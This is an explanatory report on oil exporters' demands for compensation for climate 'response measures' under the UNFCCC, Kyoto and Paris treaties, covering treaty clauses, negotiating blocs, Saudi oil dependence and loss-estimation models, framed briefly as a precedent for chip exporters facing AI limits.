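# Oil exporters' claims for compensation in the UN climate talks, and whether chip exporters would resist AI limits in the same way

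## Oil exporters, the UN climate talks and the meaning of response measures

In the United Nations climate talks, where the term originated, "response measures" are policies that countries adopt to fight climate change, considered for their side effects on other countries' economies. They include carbon taxes, subsidies for electric cars, and any other policy that lowers emissions in one place and changes what people elsewhere can sell. Since the early 1990s, Saudi Arabia and other members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) have demanded that states that cut their use of fossil fuels compensate others for the export income they lose as a result.

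An example with invented numbers shows how the side effect arises. Suppose that European governments raise the tax on petrol and diesel. Drivers buy less fuel, refineries order less crude, and the world oil price falls. An exporter that used to ship 7 million barrels a day at $80 now ships 6.9 million at $79. Its daily sales fall from $560 million to about $545 million, a loss of about $5.4 billion over a year. Slightly more than half of the loss comes from selling fewer barrels. The rest comes from the lower price, which applies to every barrel the exporter still sells, including those sold to Asian customers whose governments have not raised fuel taxes. The exporter's government must then cut spending, borrow, or tax something else, while the European governments keep the revenue from their fuel tax.

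### The treaties and the yearly conference

Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in 1992 to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that avoids dangerous interference with the climate. The convention took effect in 1994 and had 198 parties in late 2025, according to *UN Climate Change Conference* (2025), the International Institute for Sustainable Development's record of that year's talks. Numerical targets came with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, under which industrialised countries accepted limits on their emissions, first for 2008 to 2012 and then for 2013 to 2020. Developing countries, which in the UN's classification include Saudi Arabia, had no such targets. During the Kyoto years, climate policy therefore threatened the oil exporters mainly through their customers' efforts to cut emissions.

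The Paris Agreement of 2015 changed the arrangement so that every party, rich or poor, submits a national climate plan every five years and chooses its own target. The parties aim to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and try to limit it to 1.5°C. The compensation claim rests on wording in all three treaties about the side effects of climate policy.

The parties meet once a year as the Conference of the Parties, or COP. The thirtieth COP, in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, drew more than 56,000 registered participants on site, of whom about 23,500 were government delegates. Specialists negotiate technical texts in the first week, and the parties strike the larger political bargains in the second. Decisions are made by consensus, so a text can fail if even a few states formally object. In Dubai in 2023, the parties agreed for the first time to call for "transitioning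 away from fossil fuels" in energy systems. Attempts to build on that call failed in Belém and again at COP31 in Antalya in November 2026, which ended without a comprehensive deal.

### Who negotiates with whom

Most states speak through groups, and one state can belong to several at once. OPEC is an organisation and not a party to the treaties. Its officials attend the COPs, but its member governments do the bargaining. Five oil-producing countries founded it in Baghdad in 1960, and by March 2024 it had twelve members, including Saudi Arabia, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Nigeria and Venezuela. In a written statement to the International Court of Justice, which was preparing an opinion on states' climate duties, OPEC (2024) took the general position that there are many ways to reduce emissions and that the law cannot impose one rigid solution on everybody.

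Inside the talks, the Gulf exporters work mainly through the Arab Group, for which Saudi Arabia often speaks. According to IISD, the group told the Brazilian presidency in Belém that text targeting any sector of its members' economies was "off the table". Saudi Arabia also belongs to the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a looser bloc that includes China and India. That bloc presses rich countries for money and objects to unilateral trade measures, which are climate-related trade rules that one state or bloc imposes on others, such as the EU's charge on carbon-intensive imports. In Belém, its members called for developed countries to reach net zero emissions by 2030, which would leave developing countries more room to emit.

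The G77 and China, the main negotiating group of developing countries, is broader than these blocs, with more than 130 members. It includes both oil exporters, such as Saudi Arabia, and small island states, such as the Maldives. They agree that rich countries should pay more, but their interests differ on oil. The island states pursue theirs through their own group, the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS). Rising seas threaten many of its members, and at Belém it asked for a plan to close the gap between what countries have promised and what the 1.5°C goal requires.

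The European Union negotiates as a single bloc and has been among the main advocates of explicit language on fossil fuels. In Belém, it opposed a late draft because the text did not mention phasing them out. EU negotiators also said that if the conference delivered on cutting emissions, they would "move beyond their comfort zone" on adaptation finance, which helps poorer countries cope with climate change. They made this offer to developing countries as a whole, but an oil exporter had little reason to want it accepted on those terms.

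### Rent, and why the Gulf earns so much of it

The economic concept of rent helps explain the exporters' stake in these arguments. Rent is the income from selling something for more than it costs to produce, counting a normal profit for the producer as part of the cost. A bakery in a competitive town earns almost no rent, because customers would go to another bakery if it charged much more than its costs.

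Oil is different because production costs vary greatly from place to place, while buyers everywhere pay roughly the same price. Much Gulf oil is cheap to produce because it lies in very large fields on land or in shallow water. Producers in deep water or in the Canadian oil sands spend far more per barrel. As long as the world needs some of that expensive oil, the price has to cover its cost, and producers with lower costs keep the difference. OPEC members have also tried to widen the difference by holding back output.

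If the invented exporter's oil costs $15 a barrel to produce, it earns $65 of rent per barrel at a price of $80, or $455 million a day. After the European tax it earns $64 on each of 6.9 million barrels, or about $442 million. Its sales fall by $14.9 million a day and its rent by $13.4 million, because lower production costs offset only about a tenth of the lost sales. A producer with the same sales but costs of $70 a barrel would lose only $7.9 million of rent, but that is 11 percent of its total, compared with 3 percent for the low-cost producer. Gulf states, whose production costs are low, therefore tend to lose larger sums when demand falls, but they are also best able to stay in business.

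Rent also explains why a lost oil sale is hard to replace. With time and some hardship, a country whose car factories close can move the workers and capital into other industries that pay a normal return. No other industry available to Saudi Arabia earns $65 above cost on a product that sells for $80.

Saudi Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, had net income of $101.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up 34.2 percent on a year earlier, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Aramco's Profits to State Budget Revenue* (2026). That figure includes an ordinary return on capital as well as rent, but rent must make up a good part of it because Aramco's production costs are low. The Saudi state collects its share through royalties, taxes and dividends, which do not always rise with profit. The government's oil revenue fell by 1.3 percent over the same nine months.

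### How far Saudi Arabia depends on oil

Saudi Arabia's apparent dependence on oil varies with the measure. Oil brought in 446.3 billion riyals (about $119 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, or 52 percent of state revenue, according to Saudi finance ministry figures cited by the news agency AFP in *Saudi Arabia accused of playing spoiler after COP failure* (Muser Press, 2026). Oil and oil products make up 69 percent of the country's exports, according to the IMF's July review of the Saudi economy (2026).

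Saudi Arabia's dependence on oil looks milder when measured by output. Non-oil activities contributed 55 percent of real GDP in 2025, up from 45 percent in 2016. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Vision 2030 in 2016, which is meant to reduce the country's reliance on oil through tourism, industry, logistics and very large building projects. The remaining 45 percent of GDP in 2025 includes government services as well as oil, because Saudi statisticians count government services separately from non-oil activities.

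Saudi Arabia's non-oil revenue exceeded its oil revenue in the third quarter of 2026 for the first time since 2020, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Growth in Non-Oil Revenue Bolsters Saudi Budget Resilience* (2026). The quarterly figures in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia posts $22.38bn budget deficit in Q3* (2026) make this look less like a turning point. Non-oil revenue grew by a fifth, to 142.6 billion riyals, but oil revenue fell by 23 percent, to 116.5 billion, and the government ran a deficit of 84.3 billion riyals. One quarter earlier, oil revenue had been 22 percent higher than the year before.

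The 55 percent is also a less reliable guide than it looks because part of the non-oil economy depends on the state spending oil money. The IMF tracks this dependence with the non-oil primary balance, which is roughly the budget balance without oil income and before interest payments. In 2025 it was a deficit of 23.3 percent of non-oil GDP. Oil income covered most of that gap, and without it the government would have had to tax or borrow on a scale that few states have sustained for long.

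Saudi climate policy reflects the same dependence. *Saudi Arabia* (2026), an assessment by the research group Climate Action Tracker, notes that the climate plan the kingdom submitted in December 2025 makes its ambition explicitly conditional on continued fossil fuel exports and the growth they bring. Some of the oil income goes to the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, which has invested in artificial intelligence and in projects such as the new city of NEOM. Renewables supplied about 2 percent of Saudi electricity in 2024, against a target of 50 percent by 2030.

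### The 2026 war and the difference between rich and poor exporters

War broke out on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran then blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil supply (IMF 2026, April briefing). Saudi Arabia coped well at first. It sent crude through a pipeline to ports on the Red Sea, and higher prices more than made up for the barrels it could not ship. In July the IMF still expected the Saudi economy to grow by 1.7 percent in 2026.

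That month the civil war in Yemen resumed. The Houthis, the Yemeni movement allied with Iran, attacked Saudi oil facilities, airports and tankers in the Red Sea, according to Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia faces economic contraction as war woes mount* (2026). By October the IMF had revised its forecast and expected the Saudi economy to shrink by 3.3 percent, after growing 4.6 percent in 2025. Real GDP excludes the effect of higher prices, so the economy could shrink while nine-month oil income stayed nearly steady.

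The war has also damaged Saudi Arabia's alternatives to oil. Vision 2030 was in difficulty before February, and the government had cut back some of its projects. Missile attacks badly hurt tourism and aviation. Anna Jacobs, a security analyst at the Arab Gulf States Institute, told AFP that the war would push the Saudis to "rely more heavily and for longer on oil exports", and that their harder line at COP31 did not surprise her. This is one analyst's view, but the budget figures are consistent with it.

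Other exporters fared far worse. The figures below are the IMF's October forecasts, as reported in IANS's *IMF sees Gulf economies shrink in 2026 as Hormuz closure bites* (2026).

| Economy | Growth in 2026 (percent) | Growth in 2027 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | −3.3 | 7.9 |
| United Arab Emirates | −3.9 | 7.7 |
| Bahrain | −11.3 | 13.9 |
| Qatar | −15.6 | 18.8 |
| Iraq | −16.0 | 19.0 |
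| Kuwait | −16.7 | 17.1 |

If these forecasts hold, the Saudi economy will be about 4 percent larger in 2027 than in 2025, while Iraq's will only have returned to its 2025 size. The size of the fall has little to do with wealth. Kuwait is rich and Iraq is not, but their economies are forecast to shrink by almost the same amount because neither has a good export route that avoids the Strait of Hormuz. Kuwait is better able to cope afterwards because it can draw on one of the world's oldest sovereign wealth funds, while Iraq has no comparable savings. Oil has supplied well over four fifths of Iraq's state revenue in most recent years, and the government relies on that revenue to pay millions of salaries and pensions.

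Saudi Arabia is much closer to Kuwait in this respect. Its GDP was roughly $37,000 per person in 2025, its public debt is about 32 percent of GDP, and the IMF expected its foreign reserves to cover nearly fourteen months of imports. Nigeria is at the other end of the range. It pumps less than 2 million barrels a day for more than 200 million people, or under a hundredth of a barrel each, while Saudi Arabia can produce a third of a barrel a day per resident. Oil still earns most of Nigeria's foreign currency, so a lasting fall in demand would hurt a population with very little to fall back on. The compensation claim covers all of these countries, but Saudi Arabia, which has pressed it hardest, is among those best able to absorb the loss.

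Researchers who study limits on AI look at this case because such limits would also threaten the income of the few economies that sell chips and computing power. An AI limit here means an international rule that caps, pauses or halts the training of the most capable AI systems or the supply of chips for them. The oil exporters' three decades in the climate talks are a well-documented example of how governments behave when an agreement puts their main source of income at risk.

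## What the treaties promise and how the demand for compensation changed

Oil exporters base their demand for compensation on six clauses in three treaties. Each clause contains the word "shall", which in a treaty normally marks a binding duty, so the argument is about what exactly the clauses require states to do.

| Clause | Who must act | Operative words | Mention of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNFCCC Article 4.8 | All parties | "shall give full consideration to what actions are necessary" | Funding and insurance, among the actions to consider |
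| UNFCCC Article 4.9 | All parties | "shall take full account of the specific needs" of the least developed countries | Funding in general |
| UNFCCC Article 4.10 | All parties | "shall" take "into consideration" the situation of economies vulnerable to response measures | None |
| Kyoto Article 2.3 | Industrialised countries | "shall strive to implement policies and measures" so as to "minimize adverse effects" | None |
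| Kyoto Article 3.14 | Industrialised countries | "shall strive" to meet their targets so as to "minimize adverse social, environmental and economic impacts" | Funding and insurance, among the issues to consider |
| Paris Article 4.15 | All parties | "shall take into consideration" the concerns of the economies "most affected" | None |

Article 4.8 matters most, because both Kyoto clauses refer back to it. The parties promised there to consider what actions would meet the needs of developing countries that suffer from climate change or from response measures, including "funding, insurance and the transfer of technology". The article then lists nine kinds of country, starting with small islands. The eighth is countries "highly dependent on income generated from the production, processing and export" of fossil fuels, or on consuming them. The last sentence allows the COP to act "as appropriate"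 but does not require it to.

Article 4.8 demands little of the European governments in the earlier example, whose fuel tax cost an exporter about $5.4 billion a year. Together with the other parties, they must seriously consider the exporter's situation and whether funding or insurance would help. If they commission a study, hear the exporter's case, discuss an insurance scheme and then decide against it, they have probably kept their promise. They would break it by refusing to discuss the subject. Lawyers call this kind of duty an obligation of conduct, meaning that a state must make an effort but need not achieve a particular result.

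Article 4.9 concerns the least developed countries, a UN category of low-income states, and does not mention response measures. It helps the oil exporters Angola and South Sudan, which are on the UN's list, but none of the Gulf monarchies.

Article 4.10 repeats the fossil fuel wording of Article 4.8 but extends it to "Parties, particularly developing country Parties", so a rich exporter such as Norway could in principle invoke it. It also covers countries that would have "serious difficulties in switching to alternatives". The parties must consider these countries' situation "in accordance with Article 10", which created the Subsidiary Body for Implementation, a standing committee in which all parties review how they carry out the convention. A complaint under Article 4.10 therefore most naturally becomes an item on that committee's agenda.

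The Kyoto clauses go further in one respect, because they concern the harm itself. Article 2.3 applies to industrialised countries' choice of policies, and includes "effects on international trade" among the harms to minimise. Article 3.14 applies to how each of these countries meets its emission target. Under these clauses, a government that can reach its target in several ways ought to prefer the one that does the least damage abroad. If a government could either tax petrol or end subsidies to its coal mines, and chose the tax, an oil exporter could fairly cite Article 3.14 and ask why. But "strive" is only a duty to try, and neither clause contains anything about paying for the damage that remains after a government has minimised it.

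The second part of Article 3.14 required Kyoto's parties, at their first meeting in Montreal in 2005, to consider what actions were necessary to reduce the impact of response measures. The issues to be considered had to include "the establishment of funding, insurance and transfer of technology". This comes closer to a fund than any other clause, but it required the parties only to discuss one.

Article 4.15 of the Paris Agreement is shorter and weaker than the Kyoto text, and omits funding, insurance and the duty to minimise harm. The Paris Agreement also made it less clear who would owe compensation. Exporters could claim it from industrialised countries under Kyoto, but the policies that reduce oil sales under Paris include China's support for electric cars and, in principle, Saudi Arabia's own solar programme.

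The exporters gained something from Article 4.7 of the Paris Agreement, which lets countries count emission cuts that are a by-product of their "economic diversification plans" towards their climate effort. Saudi Arabia based its first national plan under the agreement on this idea. OPEC's *Input to the Katowice Committee of Experts* (2020) cites the article together with Articles 4.8 and 4.15, and treats diversification as both a contribution to climate policy and a need created by it.

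### Why none of the clauses creates a right to payment

A right to payment needs a debtor, a creditor, a measure of the loss and somewhere to take a dispute. The fossil fuel items in the convention loosely identify the creditors, and Kyoto identified possible debtors. No clause sets out how to measure the loss, and no body under the three treaties can order a state to pay.

The provisions on disputes are weak. Under UNFCCC Article 14, states that disagree about the treaty first negotiate. One can take another to the International Court of Justice only if both have accepted the court's jurisdiction over such disputes. Otherwise, a conciliation commission can recommend a solution. Kyoto's compliance committee had an enforcement branch that could penalise a country for missing its emission target, for example by suspending its right to sell emission permits. Questions about Article 3.14 went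 to a separate facilitative branch, which could only offer advice, help and recommendations.

The convention also contains explicit duties to pay. Under Article 4.3, the richer industrialised countries "shall provide new and additional financial resources" to cover certain costs that developing countries incur under the treaty. Under Article 4.4, they "shall also assist" particularly vulnerable developing countries "in meeting costs of adaptation" to climate change. An oil exporter seeking compensation would have needed a similar duty to help with the costs of adapting to response measures. Article 4.8 mentions harm from climate change and harm from response measures together, so the drafters are very unlikely to have left response measures out of Article 4.4 by accident.

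Even if states provided funding or insurance, they would not necessarily be compensating anyone. A funding programme pays for a particular purpose, such as training staff for a new chemicals industry. A donor might spend $5 million on this because of what the courses cost, regardless of how much the country was losing on oil. Compensation would be based on the loss itself, which in the example is $5.4 billion a year for as long as the tax lasts.

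Insurance more closely resembles compensation because it pays out when a loss occurs, but the insured normally pay premiums, and insurers cover events that may not happen. A fall in oil demand is the intended effect of climate policy, so an insurer that covered it would have to charge exporters roughly what it expected to pay them. If the importing states paid the premiums instead, the scheme would amount to compensation.

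The exporters read the texts as promising more. In its *Submission of views on Area (f)*, written in about 2012 for a UN forum on response measures, Saudi Arabia argued that Kyoto's two articles "irrevocably entrust" industrialised countries with minimising the harm and "explicitly call for the establishment of funding, insurance and transfer of technology". The first claim is fair, except that the articles commit these countries only to "strive" to minimise the harm. The second is wrong, because the articles only list the establishment of funding among the issues "to be considered".

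The exporters could make a better argument. States must carry out treaties in good faith, and a promise of full consideration seems to mean little if thirty years of considering never lead to a decision to act. The argument has some force against governments that resisted even a standing committee on the subject. It would support a finding that those governments had not properly considered the exporters' needs, but the remedy would be to consider them again, and the governments still wouldn't owe compensation.

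In other parts of the climate talks, rich countries have insisted on ruling out compensation in writing. When the parties adopted the Paris Agreement, they recorded that its article on loss and damage, meaning the harm that climate change itself does, provides no basis for "any liability or compensation". In Belém in 2025, they did the same for the new indicators for measuring adaptation, which create no financial obligations, "nor liability or compensation", according to the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2026). The parties attached no such disclaimer to Article 4.15, probably because the industrialised countries thought its wording too weak to need one. An exporter might still argue that the omission leaves the question open.

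### From the convention talks to Marrakesh

Oil exporters won a place in the convention during the negotiations of 1991 and 1992. In 1991, small island states seeking protection against rising seas proposed an international insurance pool, financed by industrialised countries, to compensate low-lying states for lost land. The final text left out the pool but kept the word "insurance" in Article 4.8, where it applies to oil exporters as well as islands.

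At Kyoto in 1997, with binding targets in prospect, the oil exporters openly asked for a fund to compensate developing countries that lost income because of industrialised countries' emission cuts. The industrialised countries refused, and Article 3.14 was the compromise. The proposal for a fund survived only in the article's final sentence, which lists "funding, insurance and transfer of technology" as issues for a later meeting.

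In 2001, at the seventh COP in Marrakesh, the parties agreed on the detailed rules that made the Kyoto Protocol workable. The exporters' gains included a requirement that industrialised countries report every year on how they were striving to minimise harm under Article 3.14. European governments later met this requirement with a chapter in their annual emissions reports describing their impact assessments and technology projects.

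The parties also created the Special Climate Change Fund, to be managed by the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects. One of the new fund's four purposes was to help the countries in the fossil fuel item of Article 4.8, including the oil exporters, diversify their economies. But contributions were voluntary, and the mandate covered new industries and did not mention replacing lost oil income.

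The parties also listed the actions that industrialised countries should prioritise under Article 3.14. About a decade later, Saudi Arabia repeated this list almost item by item in its submission. It asked industrialised countries to phase out tax exemptions and subsidies in all sectors that emit greenhouse gases, remove subsidies for environmentally unsound technologies, and cooperate on cleaner fossil fuel technology and on non-energy uses of fossil fuels, such as plastics. It also asked them to help developing countries produce and process fossil fuels more efficiently, and to help those that depended on exporting or consuming fossil fuels to diversify.

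On the whole, the Marrakesh list reads more like a plan to protect the market for oil than to compensate exporters for losing it. Only the last request would prepare an exporter to sell less oil. Cleaner fuel technology and new uses for petroleum would help it sell as much as before. The request on subsidies could help or hurt oil, depending on which subsidies ended. Ending public support for coal in Europe would cut emissions and might help oil at coal's expense, while ending tax breaks for motor fuel would hurt it.

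The parties then considered insurance and diversification, as the treaties required. The UNFCCC held a workshop on insurance in Bonn in May 2003 and one on economic diversification in Tehran that October. At the tenth COP, in Buenos Aires in 2004, the parties asked the richer industrialised countries to report in detail on their support for countries affected by response measures. Saudi Arabia said in its submission that there had been no progress on this and that the decision "remains unfulfilled".

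### The open claim around Copenhagen

Saudi Arabia renewed the demand in its plainest form before the Copenhagen summit of December 2009, where governments hoped to agree on what would follow Kyoto's first targets. That autumn the chief Saudi negotiator, Mohammad al-Sabban, argued publicly that if rich countries reduced their oil use to slow climate change, they should compensate oil producers. The Saudi delegation sought support from other exporters. But the help al-Sabban described was foreign investment, technology transfer, insurance and funding for diversification, which was largely the language of Article 4.8 and Marrakesh.

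The oil exporters were asking for compensation at a bad time. Oil had passed $140 a barrel in the summer of 2008, Gulf governments had saved much of the proceeds, and the countries they wanted compensation from were in recession. Poorer developing countries also wanted money from those countries to protect themselves from droughts and floods.

Copenhagen ended without a treaty. It produced the Copenhagen Accord, a short political text whose paragraph on adaptation mentions "the potential impacts of response measures" alongside the effects of climate change. The paragraph also promises money for adaptation, and an oil exporter could have tried to argue that this covered its own losses. But the accord singled out the least developed countries, small islands and Africa as especially vulnerable, and the COP took note of it without adopting it.

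In 2010 developing countries asked for a permanent forum on response measures. At the COP in Cancún that December, the parties agreed to create a forum where states could discuss the subject every year, but did not make it permanent. They also urged developed countries to try to avoid harming developing economies through their climate policies. After Cancún, the exporters' formal submissions contained few direct demands for compensation.

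Saudi Arabia's submission to the new forum illustrates the change, because the word "compensation" does not appear in it. The government asked instead for a process to check whether industrialised countries were complying with Articles 2.3 and 3.14. The process would assess how their policies affected developing countries, then whether those policies were cost-effective, and finally whether the funding, insurance and technology transfer on offer were adequate.

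The request was shrewd because a finding that a policy had caused a loss of a given size, and that the funding offered did not cover it, would have provided the measure of damage that the treaties lack. The second step would also have let oil exporters question whether a policy such as a European fuel tax was a sensible way to cut emissions at all. Industrialised countries had good reason to prefer a forum for exchanging information, and the forum largely became one.

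The submission was also tactical, as the Saudi government wanted to keep matters under the convention separate from those under Kyoto. It also objected to moving a related discussion, which had been going on since the Bali COP of 2007, into the forum, arguing that the forum should not undermine that discussion. Response measures thus stayed on the agenda of more than one negotiation at a time.

### The forum and the Katowice committee

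The forum began work after the Durban COP of 2011, with a programme of eight subjects, including the assessment of impacts, economic diversification and the "just transition of the workforce". The forum lapsed at the end of 2013, when the parties could not agree on how to continue it, and they revived it in Paris in 2015.

In 2018, at the COP in Katowice, the parties created the Katowice Committee on Impacts (KCI), a group of experts that supports the forum. Most of its 14 members come from the UN's five regional groups. They collect case studies, examine ways of estimating the effects of climate policy, and report to the forum each year. Any party can take part in the forum, which turns the committee's findings into recommendations that the COP and the Paris Agreement's equivalent meeting can adopt by consensus. A finding about lost oil income would have to pass through all these stages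 and could at most become advice.

OPEC used this opening early, in 2020, when its secretariat submitted a case study of OPEC members to the KCI, based on a model of the world economy. The study compared a future in which governments hold warming below 2°C with OPEC's own forecast, and found that OPEC economies would lose a much larger share of their income than the world as a whole. The secretariat then tested two remedies and found that neither fully made up the loss. In the first, OPEC members exported hydrogen and electricity. In the second, they also expanded manufacturing and services, and one version of this scenario added more foreign investment and higher labour productivity.

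OPEC concluded from this result that the benefits of diversification "would not compensate them" for the harm. This comes close to the old demand, but it only compares gains with losses, and the secretariat did not name a state that should make up the difference. It asked for international cooperation, foreign investment, technology transfer and financial support in the name of "a fair and just transition" in which nobody is left behind.

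"Just transition" began as a trade union term for protecting workers whose industries close to meet environmental goals. OPEC applies it to whole countries. Asking for diversification and a just transition had practical advantages for exporters over asking for a compensation fund. A fund had required rich countries to accept liability, and it had invited comparisons between Gulf incomes and those of poor countries also seeking money. The newer terms don't require anyone to admit fault, and coal miners in South Africa or oil workers in Nigeria can ask for the same thing as Saudi Arabia. But nobody could derive a sum of money from either term.

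### Belém and Antalya

The parties renewed the arrangement in Belém in November 2025 with decision 14/CMA.7. According to the UNFCCC report, the decision contains a plan of 17 activities for the forum and the KCI from 2026 to 2030, with a two-day global dialogue each year from 2026 to 2029. For the first year, the parties chose mainly workshops and information-sharing sessions. One session was to cover the effects of different paths to net zero emissions, and another the social and economic impact of national climate plans that cover the whole economy. A workshop would help countries assess for themselves the harm they suffer.

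The decision opens by citing all the treaty articles on response measures, so the compensation claim keeps its legal basis, but the text does not mention compensation. In the recommendations, the parties "encourage" one another to consider cross-border effects when they design climate policy, to attract sustainable investment and to collect better data. The workshops on assessment may matter most to exporters, because if the parties ever accepted a common method for estimating cross-border losses, exporters would have one of the missing elements of a claim. But the decision requires no such method, and each country can continue to use its own.

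The Belém plan also gives trade more prominence. One of its activities for 2026 concerns the cross-border impacts of climate policy and refers to UNFCCC Article 3.5. Under that article, climate measures, "including unilateral ones", should not amount to "a disguised restriction on international trade". Developing countries cite the article against the EU's carbon border charge. The main political decision in Belém launched a three-year dialogue on trade, which C2ES (2026), an American climate policy institute, called historic. According to Third World Network, a research and advocacy group based in Malaysia, the text on trade was a response to a call by the Like-Minded Developing Countries.

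Trade measures suit that bloc better as an issue than compensation does, because its members China and India export steel and other goods that the EU's border charge covers. The issue suits the Gulf states less well, because the charge applies to the aluminium and fertiliser they sell but not to crude oil. A Saudi negotiator who wins the argument about border charges has done little about the original complaint, the fall in oil demand. The exporters' demand has also changed. In 1997 they wanted other states to pay for the effects of climate policy, whereas an opponent of the border charge wants the EU to change or withdraw it.

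In the same period, the parties agreed in Belém to set up a mechanism for just transition. Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* (2026) reported that some delegates saw the progress on it at the June 2026 session as a positive outcome. Kung's *Just Transition Mechanism operationalised through phased approach* (2026) explained that the G77 and China wanted a dedicated body to run the mechanism. Developed countries preferred a work plan that coordinated existing bodies and used existing resources. The parties compromised in Antalya and postponed the decision on the mechanism's functions to November 2027.

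The response measures forum did less well in Antalya. The committees that prepare decisions for the COP finished late on 14 November 2026 without agreeing on it. *Cop 31 presidencies outline mode of work for final stretch of talks* (Kung, 2026) reported that disputes over response measures and over the programme for cutting emissions had apparently delayed their closing session. Negotiators tried again in the second week but reached no consensus on the forum, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), published by Third World Network.

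This failure was separate from the collapse of the Antalya pact, the conference's cover decision, although both happened in the last days. The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the pact, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The argument about response measures came up in that dispute too. Chatterjee and Kung report, from unnamed sources, that developing countries objected to a voluntary roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels and told the Turkish presidency to avoid signals that would hurt their economies. Third World Network strongly criticises the EU, and its account of the closed meetings favours developing countries, but the objection is consistent with what oil exporters have argued since 1991.

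The forum should continue despite the failure, because the Belém decision gives it and the KCI a plan until 2030. Its programme for 2027 is less certain, because the forum was to choose each year's activities at the previous November's session, which for 2027 meant Antalya. Exporters that value the forum as a permanent place on the agenda have lost little, though any that hoped to use it to reach an agreed estimate of their losses have probably lost some time.

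### What anyone has been paid

No state appears to have received a payment for lost oil income under any of the six clauses. The Special Climate Change Fund came closest to providing a channel for such payments, because one of its purposes was to help countries diversify their economies. At the Nairobi COP in 2006, the parties specified what the fund could finance for that purpose, including training and technical assistance. Donors gave the fund a few hundred million dollars over its first two decades, but they directed the money to adaptation and technology transfer and left diversification unfunded.

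Governments pay for discussions of response measures, including the KCI's meetings, the workshops and the secretariat's reports. The UN Development Programme supported the global dialogues of 2024 and 2025, which Ghana and Türkiye hosted. Even this spending is modest and insecure. According to the UNFCCC report, the parties asked the secretariat in the Belém decision to do the new work "subject to the availability of financial resources".

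Oil exporters that qualify as developing countries can also apply to the general climate funds. In 2018 the largest of these, the Green Climate Fund, approved about $2.3 million for Bahrain to protect its water supply from climate change. The grant was unrelated to Bahrain's oil income.

The one well-known attempt to collect money for forgone oil was made outside these clauses. In 2007 Ecuador, which rejoined OPEC that year, offered to leave a large oil field under the Yasuní rainforest untouched if other countries and private donors gave it $3.6 billion, about half of what it expected to earn from the oil. The offer was easier to justify than the Saudi claim, since Ecuador would have given up production itself and donors would have known what they were buying. When President Rafael Correa abandoned the plan in 2013, its fund had received about $13 million.

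## How the losses of oil exporters are estimated

Ecuador could name a sum for Yasuní because it knew roughly how much oil lay under the forest and what a barrel would sell for. It is harder to calculate the income an exporter loses when foreign drivers buy less petrol, because nobody can observe what it would have earned if other governments had not changed their fuel taxes and car standards. Economists therefore estimate that income with a model of the world energy market, and subtract the income they expect under climate policy.

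### From the baseline to the loss

The modeller first projects a baseline, the future without the policy, using assumptions about economic growth, technology and how much oil other producers can supply. The baseline includes an oil price and a sales volume for some future year. The modeller then adds the policy, usually as a carbon tax high enough to meet an emission target. As with the European fuel tax described earlier, exporters sell less oil at a lower price. An exporter's loss is the difference between its income in the two futures.

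If the policy lowers the price by a share p and the volume by a share q, both measured against the baseline, the exporter keeps (1 − p)(1 − q) of its baseline income and loses the rest:

loss share = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an exporter sells 9.5 million barrels a day at $70 today. Without climate policy, it would sell 10 million barrels a day at $80 in ten years. Climate policy lowers that future price by 7 percent and future volume by 5 percent.

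| | Price per barrel | Million barrels a day | Income per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $70.00 | 9.5 | $243 billion |
| In ten years, baseline | $80.00 | 10.0 | $292 billion |
| In ten years, with climate policy | $74.40 | 9.5 | $258 billion |

The exporter keeps 0.93 × 0.95, or 88.35 percent, of its baseline income and loses 11.65 percent, about $34 billion a year. The loss is slightly less than 7 plus 5 percent because the lower price does not affect barrels the exporter no longer sells.

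Yet the exporter's income is about $15 billion a year higher than today. Its finance minister can truthfully report a loss of $34 billion even though, as an importing country could point out, the exporter has never earned so much.

The baseline is the main point of dispute because the $292 billion will still be a projection after the ten years have passed, even though trade statistics will show the $258 billion. The exporter's economists could argue that oil would have reached $90 without the policy, which would put the loss at about $70 billion. The importer's economists could argue that the exporter would have sold only 9.6 million barrels at $72, which would put its baseline income at about $252 billion and mean that the policy cost it nothing.

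Economists must also decide which policies to count. Jonathan Pershing of the International Energy Agency (IEA), an organisation of mainly oil-importing countries, raised this problem in a volume of conference papers from the IPCC (2000), the UN panel that assesses climate research. Governments promote efficient cars to import less oil and clean up city air, as well as to limit climate change. Pershing thought that separating the effects of these other aims from those of climate policy would be "a difficult if not impossible task". The oil price had also varied by more than $50 a barrel over the previous 25 years, roughly ten times the changes that models attributed to climate policy.

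### How one model works

*Beyond Kyoto* (Lindholt 1999) illustrates the assumptions behind a percentage estimate of losses. It used a model of the oil, gas and coal markets at Statistics Norway, the statistics office of a country that itself exports oil. In the baseline, OPEC acted as a cartel and held back output. A barrel initially cost $3.30 to produce in OPEC countries and $10.90 elsewhere. The oil price rose from $21 a barrel in 2000 to $41 in 2040, when a carbon-free substitute became cheap enough to stop it rising further.

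Lindholt then added the carbon tax that industrialised countries would need to meet their Kyoto targets and keep emissions at that level. The tax began at $6.20 a barrel in 2010 and peaked at $27 in 2040. At first consumers paid most of it. Producers received only $1.10 less per barrel in 2010, because OPEC cut its output by 11 percent to support the price. From 2040 producers had to lower their price by the full amount of the tax, because otherwise consumers would have switched to the carbon-free substitute.

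Lindholt estimated the loss in petroleum wealth, which is the value today of all the rent a producer will earn. OPEC lost 19 percent of it and other oil producers about 15 percent. For oil and gas producers together, the range was 15 to 20 percent. These figures depend on the discount rate, the yearly reduction that economists apply to future income. At Lindholt's rate of 7 percent, $100 of rent in 2040 is worth about $7 in 2000. A lower rate would give more weight to the later decades, when producers bear the whole tax.

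### OPEC's estimate and the choice between price and volume

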